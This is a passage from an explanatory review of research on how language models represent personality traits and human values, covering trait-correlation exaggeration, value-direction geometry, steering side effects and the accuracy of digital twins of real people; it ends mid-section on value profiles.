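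Chatbots also differ in whether they claim to have experiences. Plisiecki, Siudaj and colleagues (2026), in *The Shared Latent Structure of LLM Psychometric Responses*, gave 45 questionnaires to 50 models and reduced each questionnaire to one score. One component explained 47.1% of the variance among these scores. When the researchers told the models to answer as a typical human, the models disagreed less on some items. A score built from the models' answers to those items without this instruction correlated at 0.864 with the component. Human ratings of the items linked the component to statements about inner life and, more strongly, to social desirability.

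The 47.1% partly results from the scoring, which gave HEXACO, for example, one score instead of six. The component also partly reflects the question of whether a model has feelings, which doesn't arise when the model describes Ruth.

Questions written for chatbots reveal more dimensions. Contreras (2026), in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, wrote 300 items about things chatbots do, such as refusing requests and adding disclaimers. Five factors replicated, and one, guardedness, was nearly independent of the others. But the models' self-descriptions had an average correlation of only 0.09 with human ratings of their responses. A chatbot's answers about itself are therefore weak evidence of its own dispositions, and even weaker evidence of how it represents other people.

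### Predicting nine questionnaires from one

In *From Five Dimensions to Many*, Liu, Lu and colleagues (2025) tested how models portray real people. They used data from 816 people in China who had completed a 20-item Big Five inventory and nine other questionnaires, on subjects such as stress, coping and self-compassion. They gave a model each person's 20 Big Five answers and told it to fill in the other nine questionnaires as that person. They then compared how strongly each Big Five trait correlated with each of the other scales in the model's answers and in people's real answers.

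The two sets of correlations matched closely, with an R² above 0.88. The models had therefore learned which traits go together and roughly how strong each link is compared with the others. A baseline that used only the similarity in meaning between items reached an R² of 0.52, so that similarity can't explain the whole match.

However, every model made the links stronger than they are in people. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, the slope relating its correlations to the human ones was 1.42, so a correlation of 0.30 in people became about 0.43 in its answers. The slope was almost the same when the model answered one question at a time, so the exaggeration didn't come from keeping a whole page of answers consistent.

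Predictions for individuals were much weaker. Across the five models for which Liu and colleagues report detailed results, the average correlation between a person's predicted and actual scores ranged from 0.37 to 0.44. A model can therefore reproduce the correlations between traits in a population without predicting individuals' scores well.

### Why prediction exaggerates correlations

A small example shows how this happens. Suppose that two scales both depend on one factor, F:

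x = 0.6F + 0.8p

y = 0.6F + 0.8q

Here p and q stand for everything else that affects a person's score on each scale. F, p and q are unrelated and each has a variance of 1. In people, the two scales correlate at 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36. Suppose a model can infer F but has no information about p or q. Its best prediction is 0.6F for both scales, so the two predictions are identical for every person and correlate at 1.

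Each prediction correlates at 0.6 with the real score, which is the highest correlation possible from F alone. But the model gives the same answers for any two people with the same F, even though 64% of the variance in each scale comes from something else.

With several factors, this kind of prediction can exaggerate every correlation while preserving the pattern. If the factors explain a share hₓ of the variance in one scale and hᵧ in the other, and the rest is specific to each scale, then

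predicted correlation = human correlation / √(hₓhᵧ)

If every share is 0.36, all the correlations grow by a factor of 1/0.36 ≈ 2.8. A human correlation of 0.1 becomes 0.28, and one of 0.2 becomes 0.56. The R² between the human and model correlations is 1, even though the model has left out everything specific to each scale.

The model could correct the exaggeration by making up the missing details. Adding a random number with the right variance to each prediction returns the correlation between the scales to 0.36 but makes the predictions less accurate. A generator with no information about anyone can also produce the correct correlation.

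| How the answers are produced | Correlation between the two scales | Correlation with each person's real score |
|---|---|---|
| From the factor alone | 1 | 0.6 |
| From the factor, plus invented details | 0.36 | 0.36 |
| Entirely invented, with the right correlation | 0.36 | 0 |

So a model that produces realistic correlations can predict individuals less accurately than one that exaggerates them. In Liu and colleagues' results, the models that exaggerated more also predicted individuals better, and the relationship was almost perfect (R² = 0.95). The exaggeration isn't peculiar to language models. A plain linear regression on the same data also exaggerated the correlations, and its slope fell from 1.55 to 1.12 as the researchers added random noise to its predictions.

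In *Plausible but Not Valid*, Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė (2026) gave 37 recent models the demographic and job details of 100 Lithuanian employees and had the models answer 68 questions about work. The best model scored 0.81 on a combined measure of similarity to human data, which included correlations and reliability. A statistical generator fitted to 163 other employees scored 0.82, although it had no information about the 100. The 100 employees' real answers scored 0.89.

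The models also blurred distinctions between subscales. A standard check for whether two subscales measure different things failed for 67% of pairs in the models' answers, compared with 33% in people's. The profiles contained so little information that this is weak evidence that the models lost any. Adding the same profiles to a statistical generator didn't improve its score either. Richer descriptions should help. Wang, Zou and colleagues (2025) got more human-like variety by giving models interview transcripts in *Generative Personality Simulation via Theory-Informed Structured Interview*.

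### Noise or real differences?

Liu and colleagues have a more favourable explanation for the exaggeration. People answer questionnaires carelessly or misread items, and this random error weakens the correlations between scales. A model that filters out the error would produce stronger correlations, closer to the true ones. Psychologists estimate the true correlation by dividing the observed one by the square root of the two scales' reliabilities multiplied together:

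corrected correlation = observed correlation / √(reliabilityₓ × reliabilityᵧ)

After Liu and colleagues corrected the human correlations in this way, the models' slopes clustered around 1.

Suppose both scales in the two-scale example have a reliability of 0.75, the average for the human data in that study. Of the 64% of variance that F doesn't explain, 25 percentage points are then measurement error and 39 are real differences between people. Correcting for the error raises the human correlation from 0.36 to 0.36/0.75 = 0.48. The model's predictions still correlate at 1 because they omit the real differences along with the error. A slope above 1 after correction would therefore suggest that a model omits real differences as well as measurement error.

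Random variation in a model's own answers can pull the slope back down, so a slope of 1 doesn't show that the model leaves out only noise. The accuracy for individuals is more informative. With a reliability of 0.75, a perfect measure of someone's true score would correlate at √0.75 ≈ 0.87 with their actual answers. The models reached 0.37 to 0.44, so they missed much of the real variation between people, though 20 Big Five answers may not contain enough information to predict it.

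Hsu, Chou and Chen (2026), in *Tracing Psychometric Inference in Large Language Models*, found exaggeration that seemed to remain after the correction. They used 272 Taiwanese students' answers to seven questionnaires with 16 subscales, covering empathy, mood, loneliness and other subjects. They put a student's answers to one questionnaire in the prompt and had the model answer the other six, using each questionnaire as the input in turn. The 14 models were small versions of Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5. The smallest Qwen chatbot understated the links between scales, with a slope of 0.52, and the largest exaggerated them, with a slope of 1.53.

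For models with at least 7 billion parameters, the slopes after correction depended on which scores the researchers compared:

| Scores compared | Pairs of scores | Slopes after correction |
|---|---|---|
| Totals for the seven questionnaires | 21 | 1.19 to 1.39 |
| All 16 subscales | 116 to 120 | 0.62 to 0.92 |
| Subscales with a reliability of at least 0.70 | 36 | 0.80 to 1.05 |
| Subscales with a reliability of at least 0.80 | 10 | 1.22 to 1.36 |

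Hsu and colleagues prefer the questionnaire totals because each Big Five trait had only two items. This gave reliability estimates as low as 0.30, and dividing by an estimate that is too low makes the human correlations look too strong. That is a fair objection to using all 16 subscales, but a total can combine quite different traits, such as all of the Big Five, and the strictest cut-off leaves only ten pairs. With the cut-off at 0.70, the slopes fall on both sides of 1. The study therefore doesn't settle whether the models exaggerate the links between traits beyond what measurement error explains.

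The study did find a distortion that prediction from shared factors can't explain. Subscales that were unrelated in people tended to have a small positive correlation in the models' answers, about 0.10 for a typical model. The formula for predicted correlations would leave a human correlation of 0 unchanged, however much the others grew. Hsu and colleagues suggest that a tendency to agree may be one cause. If so, response bias also affects the answers that models give for other people.

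### Exaggeration inside the model

Hsu and colleagues then looked for the same links between traits in the models' activations. To find a direction for each subscale, they set a made-up person's answers on that subscale to the highest or lowest possible values, chose all other answers at random, and took the difference between the average activations in the two cases. Other traits often affect directions found with this method, and the random answers prevent this.

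In the chatbot version of Qwen 14B, the similarities between the 16 directions correlated at 0.66 with the human correlations. The similarity of the items' wording explained almost none of this. In the base version, the correlation was only 0.13, yet its answers also exaggerated the links between traits, with an uncorrected slope of 1.28. A model can therefore exaggerate the links without having directions arranged in the human pattern, at least as this method measures directions.

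The researchers also trained probes to predict the students' scores from the activations. The correlations based on these predictions were too strong in all nine models tested, with slopes from 1.38 to 1.77, including in small models whose own answers understated the links. The exaggeration may be present inside every model, with small models failing to express it.

But a probe is a regression, so it can exaggerate correlations as Liu and colleagues' linear regression did. When Hsu and colleagues ran their probes on artificial data with known correlations, the average slopes ranged from 1.03 to 1.56, depending on the amount of noise. A probe trained on students' real answers could also learn the links between scales from those answers, even if the model didn't represent them. The probes are therefore weak evidence that the models store exaggerated links, though they are good evidence that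 the activations contain usable information about each student.

### Missing from the prompt or lost by the model

Exaggerated correlations suggest that a model's answers leave out much of what is particular to each person, but the prompt may never have included those details. For example, even a perfect predictor couldn't tell from Ruth's Big Five scores alone that she returned a fee.

Broad traits do seem to stay distinct inside the model when they are in the prompt. In another test, Hsu and colleagues gave the chatbot version of Qwen 14B 243 made-up Big Five profiles and tried to read the traits back from its activations. The recovered values had an average correlation of 0.996 with the ones they had set. Recovering information that the prompt contains is easy, but it would have failed if the model had merged the five traits into one or two.

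The models seemed to make little use of differences between a person's answers within a single trait. Liu and colleagues had other models read the written reasoning behind each prediction and note which of the 20 Big Five answers it relied on. They compared this with the weights in a regression fitted to people's real answers. The importance the models gave to each broad trait closely matched the regression (a correlation of 0.981), but the importance they gave to individual items matched poorly (0.207). This evidence is only suggestive, because the reasoning a model writes may not reflect how it reached its answer.

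A test that replaced the 20 answers with a short summary written by the model supports the same reading. The summary might describe someone as sensitive, imaginative and prone to worry. Average accuracy for individuals fell by only 0.015 to 0.039, depending on the model, so most of what the models used could fit into a few sentences about broad traits. When the models had both the answers and the summary, they were slightly more accurate than with the answers alone. The model had written the summary from those same answers, so the summary contained no new facts about the person. The models therefore hadn't made full use of the answers the first time.

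A direct test would use pairs of real people with the same Big Five totals but different answers to individual items. If the model's predictions for the two people differ in the same direction as their real answers to other questionnaires, the model is using the individual answers. If not, a probe could check whether the model's activations still distinguish the two people. If they do, a better prompt might be enough to fix the problem.

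## Would a few shared axes limit how a model represents one person's values?

If a model represented everyone using just a few shared axes, it couldn't distinguish people whose values differ only in ways those axes don't cover. Studies of persona space don't show that models work this way. But the limit does apply when someone describes a person to a model with a few trait scores, or reads and steers the model's activations along a few directions.

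A trait is a way someone tends to think, feel and act, while a value is a goal they consider important. *Personality Traits and Personal Values* (Parks-Leduc, Feldman and Bardi, 2015) illustrates the difference with creativity. A creative person comes up with original ideas, but someone can value creativity without acting on it. Most of what we know about Ruth, the land surveyor, is about her traits.

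### Schwartz's circle

The most widely used theory of values comes from the psychologist Shalom Schwartz. Schwartz, in *Basic Human Values*, identifies ten values that people in all cultures recognize. Nine of them fall into four groups:

| Group | Values |
|---|---|
| Openness to change | Self-direction (independent thought and action), stimulation (novelty and excitement) |
| Self-enhancement | Achievement (success by social standards), power (control over people and resources) |
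| Conservation | Security (safety and stability), conformity (meeting others' expectations), tradition (keeping customs) |
| Self-transcendence | Benevolence (the welfare of people close to you), universalism (the welfare of everyone, and of nature) |

The tenth, hedonism (pleasure), lies between openness to change and self-enhancement. The ten values form a circle. Neighbours such as self-direction and stimulation share a motivation, so people who care about one tend to care about the other. Values on opposite sides, such as self-direction and conformity, conflict. Researchers have examined this structure in more than 75 countries and found it largely universal.

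Parks-Leduc and colleagues stress that a value affects behaviour through its importance relative to other values. We can infer little about what someone will do from a high benevolence score until we compare it with their scores for achievement or security.

### How much trait scores leave open

Parks-Leduc and colleagues combined 60 studies that measured both the Big Five and Schwartz's values. These are some of the correlations they found:

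| Trait | Correlations with values |
|---|---|
| Agreeableness | Benevolence 0.61, power −0.42, universalism 0.39 |
| Openness | Self-direction 0.52, stimulation 0.36, universalism 0.33, tradition −0.31, security −0.24 |
| Extraversion | Stimulation 0.36, power 0.31, achievement 0.31 |
| Conscientiousness | Security 0.37, conformity 0.27, achievement 0.17 |
| Emotional stability | None of note |

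Only two of the 50 correlations exceed 0.50, even after a correction for measurement error that makes them larger. Before the correction, the correlation between agreeableness and benevolence was 0.45. Some of the correlations may also be overestimated, because one common values questionnaire includes descriptions of behaviour, such as "She avoids anything that might endanger her safety".

Ruth's scores show how little this narrows things down. Her conscientiousness is at the 90th percentile, 1.28 standard deviations above average, which suggests that she values security. Her openness is at the 80th, 0.84 above average, which suggests the reverse. If we treat the two traits as independent and ignore weaker links, our best guess is

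0.37 × 1.28 − 0.24 × 0.84 ≈ 0.27

standard deviations above average, or about the 61st percentile. The 95% range around that guess runs from the 7th percentile to the 98th.

Describing personality in finer detail somewhat improves predictions of a person's values. In *HEXACO personality and Schwartz's personal values*, Anglim, Knowles and colleagues (2017) gave 1,244 adults a 200-item HEXACO inventory and a values questionnaire. They predicted each value from all the traits at once, and the average correlation between predicted and actual scores was 0.39 without honesty-humility, 0.45 with it, and 0.53 with the narrower facets. Squaring these gives roughly 15%, 20% and 28% of the variance. Some of the remaining variance is measurement error, but a model with a perfect description of someone's traits would still need other information to predict most of the variation in their values.

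### Two surveyors with the same profile

Ines is another fictional surveyor, with the same Big Five scores as Ruth. A colleague makes a mistake in a boundary survey and asks them both to keep quiet about it. Ruth tells the client and Ines doesn't, because Ruth puts honesty above loyalty and Ines does the opposite.

Schwartz's ten scores may not separate honesty from loyalty either. His scheme counts both as part of benevolence, and Common Cause Foundation's *Values Map colours* (2023), which redraws one of his diagrams, lists the two words next to each other. If Ruth rates the importance of honesty at 7 and loyalty at 4, Ines rates honesty at 4 and loyalty at 7, and they agree on everything else, they get the same benevolence score.

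Ruth is at (7, 4) and Ines is at (4, 7). Projecting both onto the benevolence axis, which points along (1, 1), puts them at the same point, (5.5, 5.5), because the difference between them, (3, −3), is perpendicular to that axis. With any number of axes, two people become indistinguishable whenever the difference between them is perpendicular to every axis we keep.

Choosing the axes with the most variance can still discard whether a person rates honesty above loyalty. Some people rate every value as very important and others give lower ratings overall, so ratings of honesty and loyalty tend to rise and fall together. Suppose the two ratings are the coordinates, and the variance is 4 along (1, 1) and 1 along (1, −1). The first principal component then explains 80% of the total variance, but it mostly reflects how high a person's ratings are overall, not which of the two values they rate higher.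 Schwartz recommends adjusting for each person's average rating for this reason.

### Many profiles, but not every difference

A few axes can distinguish many people, so sharing them need not reduce people to a few stereotypes. Lu and colleagues needed as few as four components to explain 70% of the variance between roles, and 19 for Llama. If each axis has ten distinguishable levels, four axes give 10⁴ = 10,000 positions and 19 give 10¹⁹. The count depends on how precisely a model places people. If noise blurs the ten levels into five, four axes give only 625 positions, and most people will fall into the middle ones.

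But more positions along the same axes won't distinguish Ruth from Ines, because they differ in something those axes don't measure. Similarly, two people on different floors of a tower block can have the same latitude and longitude, however precisely these are recorded.

We can also work out how much a projection preserves on average. Let x be people's scores on some quality, and let p be the part that lies on the axes. PCA makes p uncorrelated with the remainder. If x has a variance of 1 and the axes keep 70% of it, then

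correlation of x and p = 0.7/√(1 × 0.7) = √0.7 ≈ 0.84

Keeping 70% of the variance is enough to put two random people in the right order about 82% of the time, if the scores follow a bell curve. But 70% is an average over everything in the description. The axes might keep 95% of the variance in sociability and none of the variance in how people weigh honesty against loyalty. If that trade-off accounts for only 2% of the total variance, losing it completely would hardly change the overall figure.

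The missing 30% could also be mostly noise, such as differences in wording, and losing it would then do little harm. More importantly, the researcher performs the projection, and the model still has its smaller components. The calculation therefore limits how much people can capture in a summary based on a few axes. It limits the model only if there is evidence that the model ignores the smaller components.

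### From averaged roles to individuals

The 70% figure describes differences between the averages of roles such as "consultant" and "bard". It doesn't measure how well the same axes would separate two consultants. Suppose role averages have a variance of 1, and individuals within a role have a variance of 3 around their average. The axes capture 70% of the variance between roles, but they could capture anywhere from none to all of the variance within roles. Their share of the total could therefore be as low as 0.7/4 = 17.5% or as high as (0.7 + 3)/4 = 92.5%. Only data on individuals could narrow that range.

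According to *An Overview of the Schwartz Theory of Basic Values* (2012), individuals differ substantially in which values they prioritize, but the average priorities of most societal groups have a similar order. Someone who saw only the averages might conclude that people hardly disagree about what matters.

Sorting people into types loses detail as well. *Do LLMs Have Values?* (2026) placed World Values Survey respondents in a space with one dimension for each of Schwartz's ten values. The respondents formed a broad continuum, which the paper divided into five archetypes. The largest, the "Curious Idealist", contains 37.1% of respondents, so a model given only each person's archetype would represent more than a third of them identically.

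### Three places where detail can vanish

Suppose a model reads about Ruth and Ines and predicts that both would tell the client. The difference between them could have disappeared at any of three points:

| Where | What happened | How to check |
|---|---|---|
| Encoding | Reading about Ruth and reading about Ines led to the same activations | Train a classifier on many such pairs |
| Reading out | The activations differ, but the researcher's direction, such as one for benevolence, gives both women the same score | Search for other directions that separate them |
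| Use | The activations differ, but the difference doesn't affect the answer | Change the activations and see whether the answer changes |

It is hard to show that a model loses information about a person at the encoding stage, partly because it doesn't have to compress the person into one vector. While writing an answer, it can use the activations at every earlier token, including those in the sentence about the fee. A classifier that fails on the last token's activation might succeed on the activations from that sentence.

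An accurate probe can still miss differences between people. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Controllable Value Alignment in Large Language Models through Neuron-Level Editing*, trained probes to detect whether a text expressed each of Schwartz's ten values, and kept only those that were right more than 95% of the time. A benevolence probe could classify every text correctly and still give Ruth and Ines the same score.

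Steering can then test whether the model uses the information a probe detects. *BACH-V* (2026) steers the model along the same direction its probe uses to detect a value, gives the model the same choice many times, and measures how the probabilities of the options change. Even if they don't change, the model might still use the information in another form.

In one study, models seem to have encoded the difference between kinds of value but confused them when making judgements. *Value Entanglement* (Cho, Li and Leshinskaya, 2026) tested whether models separate three kinds of good: moral, grammatical and economic. Moral value influenced the models' judgements of grammar and economic worth more than human norms would predict. Removing the activation directions associated with morality eliminated this excess influence, so the models must still have had usable information about grammar and economic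 worth that the moral signal had been distorting.

### Do value directions form a circle?

Han, Lim and colleagues (2025), in *Dual Mechanisms of Value Expression*, looked for directions for the ten values in several models, using 26,334 questions that real users had asked chatbots. For each value, they took the difference in average activation between responses that expressed it and responses that didn't. They did this once with no special instructions and once with instructions to prioritize the value, then extracted the axis the two directions shared.

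In Qwen2.5-7B, two principal components explained 72.5% of the variance among the ten shared axes. If the axes were spread equally across all available dimensions, two components would explain 22%. The arrangement of the axes matched Schwartz's four groups fairly well, with an R² of about 0.6 to 0.7, and matched the positions of the individual values better than chance.

This is good evidence that the model has learned how values relate to one another, but not that it represents them in fine detail. A circle lies in a plane, so ten directions that fitted the theory perfectly would need only two dimensions. The plane is a simplification even for people. In work on a refined version of the theory, Schwartz (2012) reports that each value has its own pattern of correlations with other variables. The 27.5% of variance outside the plane might contain what makes each value distinctive, or it might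 be noise.

Abootorabi, Saghafian and colleagues (2026), in *Steering Geometry*, ran a larger test with 20 values. They assumed that the values are evenly spaced around the circle, so that two values k steps apart should have a similarity of

cos(k × 18°)

Neighbours should therefore have a similarity of 0.95, and opposites −1. They compared these predictions with the cosine similarities between steering directions from seven methods. Some methods derive a direction from the difference between activations for answers that express a value and neutral answers. Others adjust the direction until the model chooses the answers that express the value. These are some of the results for Qwen3.5-9B:

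| Source of the directions | Match with the circle, base model | Match, chatbot version | Gain in value-aligned answers, base model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activations without steering | 0.22 | 0.13 | – |
| Differences between sparse features | 0.51 | 0.33 | 10.0 points |
| Differences between averages | 0.46 | 0.24 | 11.7 points |
| Optimized for the answer (OPT) | 0.11 | 0.06 | 9.6 points |
| Optimized for preferences (BiPO) | 0.12 | −0.01 | 8.9 points |

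The optimized directions changed the model's answers nearly as much as the others did, but they showed almost none of the circular arrangement. Abootorabi and colleagues suspect the optimized directions rely on shortcuts. Many different vectors can have the same effect on behaviour, as Venkatesh and Kurapath found with traits, so we can't determine how the model organizes values from the geometry of one set.

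Even the best match, 0.51, leaves about three-quarters of the variation in the ranking of similarities unexplained. The match may also be partly due to the choice of examples. Many came from arguments that annotators had labelled with several values, and an argument labelled with two neighbouring values can make their directions more similar. When the researchers favoured examples with a single label, the match weakened but remained statistically significant. They also first subtracted the average of all 20 directions, so the result doesn't show how much the values have in common, such as a general sense of approval.

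The match was weaker in the chatbot version with every method. Larger models matched better. Within the Qwen3.5 family, the match for differences between averages rose from 0.25 in the smallest model to 0.46 in the 9B model.

### What happens to the neighbouring values

Steering one value usually changes others, and some of those changes are consistent with how values are related in people. *Value Portrait* (2025) steered GPT-4o towards power, which raised its achievement score by 0.49 and lowered its universalism score by 1.10. Power is closely related to achievement and conflicts with universalism, so a person who began to care more about power might change in the same way.

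Abootorabi and colleagues steered towards each of the 20 values and measured the effect on the other 19. Directions based on activation differences favoured neighbouring values over opposite ones, while the optimized directions showed little pattern. But the researchers first subtracted the average effect of each direction and the average change in each value, so an opposite value with a negative result rose less than expected and may not have fallen.

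Yang and colleagues measured unwanted increases directly. They studied ConVA, a steering method from *Internal Value Alignment in Large Language Models through Controlled Value Vector Activation* (2025), and calculated

leakage from A to B = rise in B when steering towards A / rise in B when steering towards B

with any fall counted as zero. The average was 0.673, so steering towards one value raised each of the others about two-thirds as much as steering towards it directly would have. Yang and colleagues then edited only the small set of neurons most closely aligned with each value. Average leakage fell to 0.402, and most of what remained was between values in the same group.

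Some of that improvement may come from the denominator, which is larger for neuron editing. In Llama-3-8B, ConVA raised the success rate for achievement from 6% to 28%, and neuron editing raised it to 52%. A 10-point unwanted rise in achievement would therefore count as 10/22 = 0.45 with ConVA but only 10/46 = 0.22 with neuron editing. The change in where the leakage went is better evidence that neuron editing is more precise.

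*Are the Values of LLMs Structurally Aligned with Humans?* (2025) found that role prompts had more unexpected side effects than steering individual sparse features. It also mapped which values influence which others in each model. These maps predicted the side effects better than a map based on Schwartz's theory, so a model's values needn't be linked in the same way as a person's. In *Human Values Matter* (2026), the changes that prompts caused scored only 0.47 to 0.51 for consistency with Schwartz's theory, on a scale from 0 to 1, though the paper calls this high.

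Coupling also appears outside Schwartz's scheme. Dang, Kieu and Masud (2026), in *Scenario-based Probing and Steering Cultural Values in Large Language Models*, steered three small models along two axes from the World Values Survey: traditional versus secular-rational, and survival versus self-expression. For every unit the models moved along the intended axis, they moved between 0.72 and 0.81 units along the other. Across countries, the two axes correlate at 0.474, so a country one standard deviation higher on one should be about half a standard deviation higher on the other. The models may therefore couple the axes too tightly, although the two figures use different units, and the correlation between countries doesn't measure how closely the axes are related in individuals.

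### Values that depend on the situation

Ruth tells her client about a colleague's mistake, but she might keep her sister's secret. Her priorities could still be the same at work and at home. Suppose she gives honesty a weight of 7 and loyalty a weight of 4, and multiplies each by how much is at stake. With the client, the stakes might be 3 for honesty and 2 for loyalty, so honesty outweighs loyalty by 21 to 8. With her sister, they might be 1 and 3, so loyalty outweighs honesty by 12 to 7. Two fixed weights can explain both choices if the model can judge the stakes.

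*VALUEFLOW* (2026) treats values roughly as principles that hold across situations, and steers each one to a chosen intensity. But some people weigh the same stakes differently in different settings. If Ruth favours honesty over loyalty by 2 points at work, and loyalty over honesty by 2 points at home, her average preference is 0, the same as someone who never favours either. Representing her accurately would take a separate set of scores for each setting, so ten values in three settings would need 30 scores instead of ten.

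Dang and colleagues found that models respond differently across settings too. They wrote dilemmas about family, work and the law, such as whether a company should replace religious holidays with elective ones. In Qwen, steering had opposite effects in the workplace and legal dilemmas, so the effects partly cancelled out in the overall score. In Llama, when they combined steering with a description of a country, movement along the unintended axis was 0.36 times as large as movement along the intended one in legal dilemmas, but 0.83 times as large in workplace dilemmas.

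People's general statements about their values don't always predict their choices in specific situations either. Dang and colleagues gave 65 people in Vietnam the original survey questions and matching dilemmas. The two sets of answers were significantly related for six of the ten topics. The sample was small, so the other four may have weaker links that the test missed.

The way we describe someone's values may also affect which situations a model connects them with. Han and colleagues found that some neurons involved in expressing achievement without instructions responded to personal projects, effort and setbacks, even in text that didn't mention achievement. Neurons specific to instructed values responded more to explicit keywords, such as "warning" and "threat" for security. If models process descriptions of other people in a similar way, a model could learn more about when Ruth puts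 honesty first from the story of the returned fee than from the word "honest". This is untested, because they studied only the values that models themselves express.

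## How accurately do models predict individual people's values and choices?

Models can predict many of a person's attitudes fairly well if they have a long interview and plenty of that person's other answers, but they are poor at predicting what people do with real money. Researchers test this with digital twins, which are models that answer new questions as one real person would. No set of inputs fully captures a person, so *Synthetic Personalities* (2026) calls every twin a "lossy representation". These tests show how much is lost, but they can't always show whether the model failed to use information about the person or was never given it.

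### What a two-hour interview adds

In *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) had an AI interviewer talk to 1,052 American adults for about two hours each, on subjects from their childhoods to their debts and politics. The participants also answered the General Social Survey (GSS), a long-running survey of American attitudes and circumstances, filled in a Big Five questionnaire, and played five games for real money. Two weeks later, they repeated the survey, questionnaire and games.

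A model then answered 150 GSS questions as each person, without seeing that person's answer to the question it was predicting. Park and colleagues first used GPT-4o and later Claude Opus 5.5. The results below are from Claude Opus 5.5. The last column shows accuracy on a scale where 0% matches guessing the most common answer and 100% matches the participants' own consistency.

| Basis for the prediction | Correct answers | Share of the gap closed |
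|---|---|---|
| The most common answer, for everyone | 59.3% | 0% |
| Age, gender, race, party and ideology | 60.4% | 5% |
| A paragraph the person wrote about themselves | 59.7% | 2% |
| The person's other survey answers | 69.3% | 50% |
| The interview | 69.4% | 50% |
| The interview and the other survey answers | 72.8% | 67% |
| The person's own answers two weeks later | 79.5% | 100% |

Many studies instead divide a model's accuracy by the retest figure. The best twins score 92% on this measure, but a guess that ignores the individual scores 75%.

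The 79.5% retest figure isn't a strict ceiling either, because a perfect twin could beat it. For example, someone who says "yes" to a question 80% of the time, independently on each occasion, will give the same answer twice 0.8² + 0.2² = 68% of the time, but a twin that always predicts "yes" will be right 80% of the time.

The interviews helped more with facts about people's lives than with their moral views. Park and colleagues also report Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance (0 is chance and 1 is perfect). For facts and behaviours, kappa was 0.46 with the interview alone and 0.49 with the survey answers added, compared with 0.63 for the retest. For social and moral attitudes, it was 0.27 with the interview alone, 0.37 with the survey answers alone, 0.40 with both, and 0.62 for the retest. Someone's other opinions apparently predict their moral opinions better than their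 life story does.

The study's closest match to Ruth's decision to return a fee is a set of games in which participants decided, for example, how much money to give to a stranger. None of the prompts predicted these choices more closely than the sample average did. Within each game, the correlation between predicted and actual choices averaged 0.04 when the model was given demographics and 0.11 when it was given the interview and survey, compared with 0.44 for the retest. The model seems to have relied on its own default. With no information about the person, it sent half its money to a partner in a trust game, and with an interview and survey answers it still sent 52% on average. The real participants sent 68%.

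Three of the researchers co-founded Simile, a company that develops simulations of people. This is not a strong reason to doubt their results, because the results are mixed.

### Accurate on average, wrong about individuals

A twin can be accurate just by predicting what most people say. Suppose four surveyors rate from 1 to 7 how willing they would be to report a colleague's mistake, and two models predict their ratings. Accuracy is 1 minus the ratio of the average error to the largest possible error, which is 6.

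| | Ruth | Ines | Omar | Lena | Accuracy | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actual rating | 7 | 5 | 6 | 6 | – | – |
| Model A | 6 | 6 | 7 | 5 | 0.83 | 0 |
| Model B | 5 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 0.67 | 1 |

Model A predicts about 6 for every surveyor because surveyors usually give that answer. Its predictions are never off by more than a point, but they don't show which surveyors are more willing than others. Model B's predictions are all two points too low, but they rank the surveyors correctly. Model A is more accurate, even though only Model B captures differences between individuals.

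The best-known public data on digital twins has this problem. *Twin-2K-500* (2025) contains the answers of 2,058 Americans to more than 500 questions about personality, thinking skills, economic preferences and other subjects. Twins based on GPT-4.1 mini were 71.72% accurate across 17 tasks, which is 87.67% of the participants' accuracy in repeating their own answers when retested. Neither figure measures how well the twins captured differences between people.

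Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, tested that by inviting the same participants to take part in 19 new studies. The studies had 164 outcomes, such as attitudes to hiring algorithms and willingness to share a news article. GPT-4.1 answered the same questions with different amounts of information about each person:

| What the model knew | Accuracy | Correlation across people |
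|---|---|---|
| Random answers, with no model | 0.629 | 0.001 |
| Nothing about the person | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| Over 500 previous answers | 0.748 | 0.197 |

Giving the model a person's 500 answers raised accuracy by only 0.014 over giving it no information about the person. The correlation improved more, from 0.080 to 0.197, but the twins' answers still account for only about 4% of the differences between people (0.197² ≈ 0.04). The model with no information about the person reached 0.080 because some participants saw different versions of a question. People's own inconsistency can't explain a correlation as low as 0.197. Even if they were as inconsistent as in Park and colleagues' games, a perfect twin could reach √0.44 ≈ 0.66.

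For one outcome, how much people felt a lack of control, using the full set of answers instead of demographics alone raised the correlation from 0.105 to 0.555 but raised accuracy only from 0.892 to 0.907.

Park and colleagues' best twins reached a correlation of 0.86 on the Big Five, but this compares the five trait scores within each person, so a model can do well by knowing which traits people usually score high on. A model given only demographics reached 0.73, although its average error was no smaller than that from predicting the sample average for everyone. When the correlation was calculated across people, the twins built from interviews reached 0.56, compared with 0.86 for the retest.

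On the attitude questions, however, Park and colleagues' twins did distinguish individuals. For questions with ordered answers, the twins with both interviews and surveys reached a correlation of 0.64 across people, compared with 0.76 for the retest. These are latent correlations, which estimate the link between the opinions behind the answer options. They tend to be higher than ordinary correlations, but that is unlikely to explain the whole difference between 0.64 and 0.197.

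The choice of questions probably matters more. A GSS answer is often easy to infer from other GSS answers, whereas Peng and colleagues deliberately tested new situations. When Park and colleagues' twins made choices in games, their correlations were as low as those Peng and colleagues found. A newer model may also have helped, but Peng and colleagues' best correlation with any setup was only 0.232, even though they tried GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro.

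### Does more detail keep helping?

In these studies, the gains from giving a model more information about a person level off quickly. When Park and colleagues randomly removed 80% of each interview, accuracy on the GSS fell only from 69.4% to 67.1%. Peng and colleagues cut each person's 128,000 characters of answers to a 13,000-character summary, and the digital twins performed about as well. If people differ in many ways and a model uses all of them, additional information should keep improving its predictions.

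Every kind of twin was more accurate with Claude Opus 5.5 than with GPT-4o, but the gain from extra detail was nearly the same. Using the interview and survey instead of demographics raised accuracy by 12.1 points with GPT-4o and 12.4 points with Claude Opus 5.5.

Very short descriptions of someone's values can also preserve a lot. Sorensen, Mishra and colleagues (2025), in *Value Profiles for Encoding Human Variation*, had Gemini 1.5 Pro read some of a person's past ratings, such as which comments they found toxic, and write a value profile in plain English. A profile might say that the person has a "high tolerance for offensive language". They then trained a smaller model, Gemma 2 9B, to predict the person's other ratings from the profile, and measured the information it provided:

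information = loss without the profile − loss with the profile

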